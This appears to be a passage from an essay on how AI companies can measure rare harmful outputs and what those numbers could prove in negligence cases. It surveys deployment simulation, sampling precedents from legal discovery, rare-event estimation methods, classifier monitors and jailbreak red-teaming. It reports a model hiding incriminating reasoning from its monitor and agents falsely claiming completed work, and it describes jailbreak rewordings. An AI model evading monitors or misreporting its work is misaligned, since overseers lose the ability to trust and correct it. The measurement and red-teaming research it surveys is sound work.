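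The simulation did better at discovering this behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. They knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this is limited evidence that the search would find others.

OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If that limit applied to all 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT received each day in 2025, a misbehaviour could occur 12,500 times a day without being measurable. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set a higher threshold of about one in 35,000. They assumed that their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The zero-event bound for 700,000 conversations is about one in 233,000,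 but it holds only if somebody would recognise a new problem from a single example.

### What the graders and the data leave out

Every rate in the study depends on automated graders. OpenAI had validated them for earlier work, but the study does not correct the reported rates for the graders' errors. Checking the forecasts against real traffic does not solve this, because the same graders produced both figures. If a grader misses half the harmful answers in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

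Some graders also read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to judge whether it meant to deceive. This is a problem if newer models reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI used deployment simulation again for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding-agent tasks from its own employees. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula above gives intervals of about 0.04% to 0.08% for Astra and 0.10% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

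A fall in the monitor's recall could also explain the lower rate of flags. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor had 90% recall for Sol but only 45% for Astra, and raised no false alarms, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra. Such a large fall seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. But a company that wants credit for a lower rate of flags should measure recall separately for each model.

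The data are incomplete too. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and requests that other companies' software sends through the API. Some of these may well be riskier than the conversations it included. People may prefer a temporary chat for a question about suicide or drugs, and a business may use the API to give customers advice that no OpenAI employee sees. Sampling more of the included conversations would not show what happens in the excluded ones.

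Some of these exclusions are reasonable, since users who refuse permission have a claim to privacy. A company could still ask a few thousand of them to consent to a one-off audit, or run the audit with software that reports only totals. If it does neither, it should state which traffic the audit covered and not apply the measured rate to the rest.

### Audits by outsiders

People who sue AI companies usually cannot sample the companies' traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of misalignment with those in real traffic.

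Forecasts from the public data were less accurate but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. On six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as on the others. Most WildChat conversations are short chats, and they are now two or three years old.

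An expert witness could use this method against a developer whose model is publicly available. Walters had no figures on how often ChatGPT invented accusations, so an estimate within a factor of three would have helped him. However, a sample of 100,000 conversations can reveal only fairly common problems. If none of them contained an invented accusation, the rate could still be as high as 0.003%. The developer could also reply that its current traffic is different, but it would have to produce its own figures to prove it.

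### Courts that accept samples of unread documents

American courts have accepted random samples as a check on unread material in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Large companies may have to search millions of emails, and many use software that learns from lawyers' decisions about a few thousand documents and then ranks the rest. Nobody reads most of the low-ranked documents, so the other side wants to know what they contain.

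*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012) was the first decision to approve this kind of software. Five women had sued an advertising group and its American public relations company, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search and proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 that the software ranked highest, at a cost of $200,000. Magistrate Judge Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many important emails would rank below that cutoff.

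He accepted a plan in which lawyers trained the software in seven rounds and then read a random sample of 2,399 documents from those it had marked irrelevant. The sample size comes from the interval formula. For 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points, in the worst case where half the documents are relevant,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.02² ≈ 2,401.

A small adjustment for a collection of three million reduces this to 2,399. The figure became common in document review, but it does not suit rare harms. A margin of two percentage points on a billion outputs is 20 million outputs. If a sample of 2,400 contains no harmful outputs, the zero-event bound is 0.125%, which still allows 1.25 million harmful outputs in the billion.

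The women objected that the plan did not say how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before MSL had failed. Peck refused to set a number in advance, because the importance of the documents mattered too. He wrote that one "hot" document, meaning a highly relevant one, might require MSL to retrain the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter. The same approach makes sense for AI outputs, where an auditor who finds one answer that could kill somebody should not simply average it with 9,999 harmless ones.

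Peck also wrote that the rules of discovery do not require perfection, and that having people read everything was not the "gold standard" many lawyers believed it was. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70% to 75% of the time. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searching 40,000 documents believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. These experienced professionals could not tell how much they had missed, which is a good reason to sample the documents a search does not return.

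Other courts soon faced similar disputes. The *TAR Case Law Primer* (2017), from the Sedona Conference, a legal research organisation, analyses decisions by more than 30 courts and agencies on the method, which lawyers call technology-assisted review (TAR).

### A low miss rate that proved too little

Lawyers call a sample of the discarded documents an elusion test, because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. A dispute decided in July 2023 in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how easily people can misread one. The court had appointed a special master, Philip Favro, to settle the companies' arguments about emails.

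Deal Genius searched its emails with keywords, which excluded 590,706 documents. Its lawyers read a random sample of 2,397 of these and found two that were relevant, for an estimated elusion rate (the share of excluded documents that are relevant) of 0.08%. The excluded set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. He gave no confidence interval, but finding two in a sample of 2,397 is consistent with anywhere from about 70 to 2,000 relevant documents in the larger set.

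O2COOL then asked for another keyword search of the discarded documents, which produced 28 more documents, all relevant. Favro wrote that this raised questions about the elusion test's reliability, since the sample had included none of the 28. But the sample contained only 0.4% of the discarded documents, so it had about an 89% chance of missing all 28. The new search was consistent with the estimate of 530 and gave little reason to doubt the test.

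He had a better reason for ordering Deal Genius to keep looking. A low elusion rate may mean only that relevant documents were rare to begin with, and calculating recall also requires knowing how many of them the search found. If the 54 documents Deal Genius had just produced from its repeated search were all it had ever found, 530 missed documents would mean a recall of only 9%. Counting the more than two thousand others it had produced late in the case would raise recall to roughly 80%, while the elusion rate would stay at 0.08%.

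AI companies can make the same mistake with monitors. In the earlier invented example, 0.01% of the outputs that the monitor passed were harmful (ten of 98,911). Harmful outputs were rare to begin with, so the rate would have been only 0.1% with no monitor at all. Favro mentioned that parties might agree to stop searching when elusion falls below a benchmark such as 2%, though he added that they might search further where relevant documents are rare. A company with no monitor would easily meet that benchmark. An audit of passed outputs is good evidence of care only if the company also reports how many harmful outputs the monitor caught.

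Deal Genius had to review the results of one more search, which came to 50 documents including attachments and related emails. Favro considered that a modest burden and didn't ask anyone to read the other 660,000. He weighed the burden of the next step against what it might turn up, much as in the Hand formula.

The discovery cases support sampling as a method, but they apply rules of court procedure, not negligence law. They also involve an opponent who can check the work. MSL agreed to show the women every non-privileged document in its samples, including those it considered irrelevant. Nobody outside an AI company ordinarily sees its sample or can challenge its labels. An error rate that is reasonable in discovery may also be far too high for a medical chatbot, because a missed output may lead to someone's death rather than a lost lawsuit.

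### Whether auditing improves quality

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals found that measuring errors does not necessarily reduce them. The Board decides veterans' appeals against decisions about their benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

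Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used the random selection as a natural experiment. The drafts that the attorneys checked should have been no better or worse, on average, than the rest, so a difference in later outcomes would show the effect of the check. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the researchers found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

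From internal records, Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because scoring well on "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. An office that publishes its own accuracy score has a reason to define errors narrowly, and its attorneys then have no reason to write to a judge about problems outside that definition. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than the year before, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary by the same researchers. One of them, David Ames, who had run the department's quality review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

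The experiment could not detect every possible benefit. If judges took more care with all their drafts because any of them might be checked, the checked and unchecked cases would have improved equally, and comparing them would not reveal the improvement. The Board could also have used the errors to train its judges, but a later review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Board had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

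An AI company depends even more than the Board on finding causes, because the Board could correct the drafts it sampled, while an AI company usually examines outputs after users have received them. Auditing one output in 10,000 protects people only if the company uses what it finds to change the system, as a laboratory can use rescreened smear slides to learn which technicians need more training. Under the Hand formula, an audit that leads to no change has prevented no loss, and it may hurt the company in court by proving that the company knew about the problem.

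A company can test the effect of its changes more easily than the Board could. It can apply a fix to a random half of its traffic for a short time and compare the rates of harm in the two halves. If the original rate is 0.1% and the fix halves it, graders would have to read about 47,000 outputs from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a minute per output and $20 an hour, reading both samples would cost about $31,000. For a grave harm, the company should apply the fix everywhere at once and compare the rates before and after, although other changes in the traffic would make that comparison less reliable.

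## Statistical guarantees about rare harms

Reading a few thousand outputs can rule out a harm rate of one in a thousand. If a service produces a billion outputs a day, that is far too weak for a harm that could kill someone. A company may therefore want a statistical guarantee about a much lower rate. An example is 95% confidence that, on requests like those users sent in October, the model recommends a dose above the maximum on the drug's label in fewer than one output in ten million.

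### What the guarantee means

The guarantee covers one kind of harm, as one grader classifies it, in one version of the model. It also applies to one distribution of inputs, meaning how often users send each kind of request. If that distribution changes, the rate of harm can change even if the model stays the same.

The 95% means that a model whose true rate is above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a company tested twenty versions that were all slightly above the limit, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one passed. A company that keeps adjusting and retesting its model until it passes should therefore report the failed attempts too.

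Harm can still occur when the guarantee holds. At a rate of one in ten million, a service with a billion outputs a day would produce about 100 harmful outputs a day, or 36,500 a year. To have a 95% chance of producing none in a single day, it would need a rate below about one in 20 billion.

### Where plain sampling runs out

If reviewers find no harmful outputs among n, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Bounding the rate at one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million outputs, all harmless and all correctly judged. Reading them at a minute each would take 250 people a year and cost $10 million, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Finding a single harmful output would raise the bound to about 1.6 in ten million.

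An automated grader with a 1% false positive rate would be much cheaper, since people would have to check only the 300,000 harmless outputs it flagged, at a cost of about $100,000. But if the grader's recall were 70%, the sample would have to grow to 43 million, and recall is especially hard to measure for a harm that almost never happens.

Engineers had met this problem in cars and aircraft. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence, the number of miles required, with no deaths at all, is

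n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

At 95% confidence this gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The engineering paper *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection applies to RAND's figures in the billions, but not to the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula above.

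Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of critical systems such as flight controls typically wanted a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. If the probability was 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, a tester running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise thought that anyone claiming a level of reliability could scientifically justify only a "relatively modest" one.

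AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than they operate in real use. A chatbot nearly fits this exception, because its developer can generate 30 million answers in parallel. A service with a billion outputs a day produces that many in about 43 minutes. Judging the answers is the difficulty, since, as Butler and Finelli also noted, checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

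### Making the harm common, then correcting for it

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers that somebody has to generate and judge. They used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, to estimate the probability that a model answers a particular request harmfully. The method samples from a situation in which the event is common and then corrects for the difference.

1. Collect examples of safe and unsafe answers, and average the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) over each group. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations makes the model more likely to write something harmful.
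2. Bring this unsafe model closer to the original, by blending the two or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. Choose the settings that should give the most stable estimates, using a tenth of the requests.
3. Have the unsafe model answer each request many times, and grade the answers.
4. Weight each harmful answer by p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would have written exactly that answer and q is the probability that the unsafe model would. Add the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

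Suppose the unsafe model answers a request 500 times and 250 of the answers are harmful. If each harmful answer was 5,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe model than from the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The original model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is then 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, asking the original model 500 times would have had a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

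In tests on the 313 harmful requests and five small models described earlier, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and in the best cases it needed only 5% of the samples.

However, the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Agreement is therefore well established only for probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 or more. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method gave a probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. An estimate will be too low if the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, and the samples may not reveal this.

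The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but an injured user's expert usually cannot. Angell and colleagues also tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

### Forecasting from a small test

A company also needs to know about requests nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a few hundred or a thousand requests how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour, and studied how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. This method did not require any of the test requests to produce a harmful answer.

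The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. They then extend the line to estimate the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

Suppose, for illustration, that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of one in ten. A test that recorded only one answer per request would almost certainly have found nothing wrong with the first 1,000.

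The main experiment used 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first group, those that were not within a factor of ten missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, though mostly for requests that were very unlikely to succeed anyway. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

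To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. A smaller test sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its average error was only a factor of 1.5, and its forecasts of whether any request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead of the probability of a specific sentence.

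Jones and colleagues simulated deployments with up to about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extending the line by a factor of a million, which they think would need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli had warned against this kind of step. In their example, programmers had removed six bugs from a program, and a line through the falling failure rates predicted that it would be safe enough for flight once they had removed 23. The line fitted well, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could have checked the prediction. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to think that a model accurate for moderately rare failures stays accurate for extremely rare ones.

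An AI company, unlike an aircraft maker, can check its forecast in stages. It can release a model to 1% of its users, compare the result with the forecast, and revise the forecast before releasing the model to the rest. The evidence grows with the number of people exposed to the risk. Jones and colleagues recommend updating forecasts during deployment for much the same reason.

### Scoring an estimate of something very rare

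A company choosing between such methods needs a way to measure how good their estimates are. Squared error is unsuitable for rare harms because it is tiny even when the estimate is zero and the true probability is one in a billion. From that estimate, the company may conclude that it has nothing to prevent.

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) was the first paper to define the problem for language models, which it called low-probability estimation. Given a model and an exact procedure for generating random inputs, the task is to estimate how often the model's output has a property too rare to find by sampling. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers, and the property was that a given token was the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get close approximations of the true probabilities,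 which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

Wu and Hilton scored each method by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability, q is the estimate, and lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero, which some of the methods often gave, has an infinite score. So they adjusted the estimates using the true answers, which a company would not have.

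Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero and has a setting, α, that controls how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the penalties are about equal, and above that underestimates are penalized more. They also introduced a method based on splitting, which starts with many random activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round and nine rounds are needed, the probability is one in a billion.

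The best method depended on the setting. With α = 1.5, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. With α = 2, an older method by Wu and Hilton did best because it tends to overestimate. A company's choice of method can therefore bias its estimates, and a court should ask in which direction, because a method that tends to underestimate will make precautions look unnecessary.

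These methods are a long way from practical use. The models were tiny, the inputs were strings of random tokens, and a single token stood in for a harm. The new method may also count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

### Why a lower bound is easier than an upper bound

Unlike an estimate, which can be too high or too low, a bound should hold. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) looked for bounds on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. They began with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a sampled rate. When no sampled answer is harmful, its lower bound is zero and its upper bound is too high to be very useful.

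Their own method treats all possible answers as a tree. The model starts at the root and chooses one token at each branching, so the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The search follows branches that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. When the text so far is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it leaves out any harmful branches the search has not found. This holds even if the search is badly guided, and it requires no confidence level.

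In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and showed only that the probability of a harmful output was between zero and 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least about four in ten million.

An upper bound has to treat every answer the search did not find as possibly harmful. Only complete answers that the grader has passed can count as harmless, because an answer can start harmlessly and become harmful later. To prove an upper bound of one in ten million, the search would have to find harmless answers that together make up 99.99999% of the probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers of 128 tokens, and the probability is usually spread across very many of them. A company therefore still needs sampling to get a useful upper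 bound.

Even a sound bound is only as good as its grader. In most of the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, the grader was a list of three words, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful. The four methods fix different things in advance:

| Method | Inputs | Grader | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | One prompt at a time, mostly from a set of 313 | An AI model | Five small open-weight models |
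| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Random draws from one source of prompts | A specific sentence, keyword or multiple-choice answer | Versions of Claude from 2024 |
| Low-probability estimation (Parulekar and Liu) | Random tokens from eight recipes | Whether one token ranks first | Models with one to four layers |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | One prompt | Mostly a short list of words | Three small open-weight models |

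All four also fix the model version, so none of the resulting numbers automatically applies after an update.

### Users who search for failures

A guarantee about average traffic is weakest against people who are deliberately seeking harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the system. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective wording. A user could find such a wording by trial and error and then share it.

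Suppose 1,000 people learn of a wording that produces a harmful output one time in five, and each uses it ten times a day. They will get 2,000 harmful outputs a day. If the service produces a billion outputs a day, that is two in a million, or 20 times the guaranteed limit, even though these people make only one in 100,000 of the requests. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model, and they acknowledge that real ones may. For deliberate misuse, a company would do better to report how many attempts a skilled attacker needs than what share of all traffic is harmful.

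### Changing traffic

Ordinary users can break the guarantee without meaning to. If all the harm comes from questions about drug doses, and these grow from 1% of traffic to 3%, the overall rate of harm triples. A flu epidemic or a partnership with a pharmacy chain could cause that growth within weeks. Deployment simulation uses recent conversations, but these cannot include requests users have not yet thought to make.

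A company can limit the damage by putting a date on its guarantee, giving separate rates for the most dangerous kinds of request, and repeating the test when those requests become more or less common. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach to regulating driverless cars. Since nobody could establish the cars' safety before release, they wanted rules that would require pilot studies and scheduled reviews, and would change with the results.

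### Failures that come together

The figure of 3/n assumes that the sampled outputs are independent. If the 30 million outputs come from 300,000 long conversations, and a conversation that goes wrong does so throughout, the company effectively has only 300,000 observations. The bound is then one in 100,000 rather than one in 10 million. The company can avoid this problem by sampling one output from each conversation.

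A more tempting mistake is to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards without checking whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a model writes something harmful once in 100,000 outputs and a monitor misses one harmful output in 100. Both rates are easy enough to measure, and multiplying them implies that a harmful output gets past the monitor once in ten million outputs. That figure is valid only if the monitor catches this model's harmful outputs as reliably as it catches harmful outputs in general. If the odd requests that cause the model to fail also cause the monitor to miss half of the resulting harmful outputs, one gets through every 200,000 outputs, 50 times as often.

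Engineers tried the same shortcut with flight software. They had separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, hoping that the teams would not make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also showed that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, even though that rate might be about a thousand times higher than the one calculated by multiplying the versions' separate failure rates. An AI company should therefore measure how often harm gets past all its safeguards together, which requires the large sample that multiplication was supposed to make unnecessary.

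### Agents

For an AI agent, the output may not show whether harm occurred. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder is backed up and disastrous if it isn't. A grader who sees only the command cannot tell which, and a low rate of harm measured in a test environment with backups does not apply to a customer without them. The distribution of inputs therefore has to include the state of customers' computers and any other systems the agent can reach, which the developer may know little about.

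Agents also take many actions for each task. If one action in ten million causes harm and a task takes 1,000 actions, about one task in 10,000 will cause harm. Angell and colleagues have sketched how to extend importance sampling to longer exchanges by simulating the user's replies, but they have not tested it. A company could more easily guarantee that its agent has no permission to delete anything than that the agent will rarely delete the wrong thing.

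### What the number could prove in court

A company that has estimated its rate of harm will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. On Choi's view, harm is foreseeable if the company could have foreseen the general kind of injury, and an estimate of 100 overdose recommendations a day makes the risk of overdose obvious. An upper bound alone shows less, because it is consistent with no harm. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can produce the harm, and the tree search also supplies examples.

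The number can also serve as P, the probability of harm, in the Hand formula, where upper and lower bounds help opposite sides. The monitor from the earlier example costs $2,000 per million outputs and catches 60% of the harmful ones, which cause an average loss of $50,000 each. It pays for itself if more than about one output in 15 million is harmful.

- If the company can show that the rate is below one in 20 million, it did not need the monitor.
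- If the claimant can show that the rate is above one in ten million, reasonable care required the monitor.
- If the company can show only that the rate is below one in ten million, the formula gives no answer, because the true rate could be on either side of one in 15 million.

In the last case, the company may win because the claimant has to prove carelessness. The claimant could reply that only the company had the traffic data and that it could have narrowed the range by testing more. Since sound lower bounds are easier to get than useful upper bounds, better methods may at first help claimants more, provided they can get access to the model. But a claimant would have to combine a lower bound for one prompt with how often people send that prompt, which only the company knows.

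The company might also argue that 95% confidence is stricter than a civil court requires, since a claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. At 50% confidence, 30 million clean outputs would put an upper bound on the rate of about one in 43 million. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A court should be wary of this argument, because a confidence level is not the probability that the claim is true, and a model that was too dangerous could pass such a test half the time.

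The court also has to ask whether some users face a higher risk than the overall rate. Suppose that rate is one in ten million, but all the harm falls on users who are thinking about suicide, and they receive one in 1,000 outputs. Their rate is then one in 10,000. A safeguard applied only to their conversations would prevent 1,000 times as much harm per output covered as one applied equally to all traffic. The company could therefore owe them that safeguard even if its guarantee about average traffic was true.

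## Classifier monitors that screen every output

A company can act on each of a monitor's scores immediately, so a monitor, unlike an audit, can stop an output before it hurts someone. An audit can look at one output in 10,000 and take a month over it, but a monitor has to be cheap enough to run a billion times and fast enough that users will tolerate the delay.

A count of flags is a poor measure of harm because many flags are false. The company still needs an audit to estimate its rate of harm, and it should audit the monitor too.

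### From a score to an action

Running a capable AI model over every exchange could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes the monitors Google DeepMind uses against cyberattacks. Developers therefore use a cascade, which usually has three steps.

1. A cheap classifier scores every exchange. If the score is below a threshold, the user gets the answer as normal.
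2. If the score is above the threshold, a costlier classifier checks the exchange again.
3. If the second score is also too high, the system blocks the answer, logs the exchange for later study or escalates it to a person.

A first-stage flag leads only to another check, so the company can set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds. The system uses the cheap classifier's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends a request to a larger model only when the score falls in between. This saves money on obvious cases, but it lets the cheap classifier flag a request without a second check.

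The company also has to decide whether the user waits for the check. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI pauses an answer partway through when a classifier flags it, then resumes or blocks it after a second check. Its monitor for misaligned agents, which looks for actions the user did not authorise, runs while the agent keeps working. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes, and it doesn't apply the monitor to one of its older APIs.

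A company's monitor may not score every output. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for monitoring live traffic. If a monitor falls behind, it loses data unless the operator chooses to slow down the answers instead. Losing data is a reasonable default for research, but a company that says it screens every output should count how many outputs its monitor scored, and how many of those it scored before the user saw them.

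### What the classifier examines

The answer "Yes, that amount is safe" is harmless if the user asked about coffee but could be fatal if they asked about painkillers. A classifier that sees only the output cannot distinguish these cases. An exchange classifier scores the output together with the conversation that led to it, checking the prompt first and then the answer repeatedly as the model writes it. Including the conversation also makes it harder for someone to get dangerous information through an answer that looks innocent out of context.

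A probe is a classifier that uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Developers set the weights by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless.

Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so one odd word does not trigger a flag. It also tended to make different mistakes from their separate classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining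 two classifiers.

However, a probe works only on the model it was trained for, and only someone with access to that model's internals can use it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, point out that a business using another company's API cannot examine the model's activations. They stand to benefit from this argument because they are designing a chip to run separate classifiers, but the point is correct. A court could reasonably expect a developer to consider a probe without expecting the same of a deployer that uses the model through an API.

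### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs, that were meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of rules on what Claude may and may not discuss, and used Claude to generate training examples from it. It tested the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

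Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system, a practice known as red-teaming. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype and did not find a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break the system, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

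Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic later compared that design with three successors. In their results below, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures | Red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
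| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final decision gave the probe's and classifier's scores roughly equal weight. Anthropic ran it on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means the flags do not affect users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this design. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

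Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals when Anthropic added the classifiers, measured on 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 refusals, was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so on their figures refusals fell by about a third. The two designs in between refused even less. The reduction in computing is much larger and better established.

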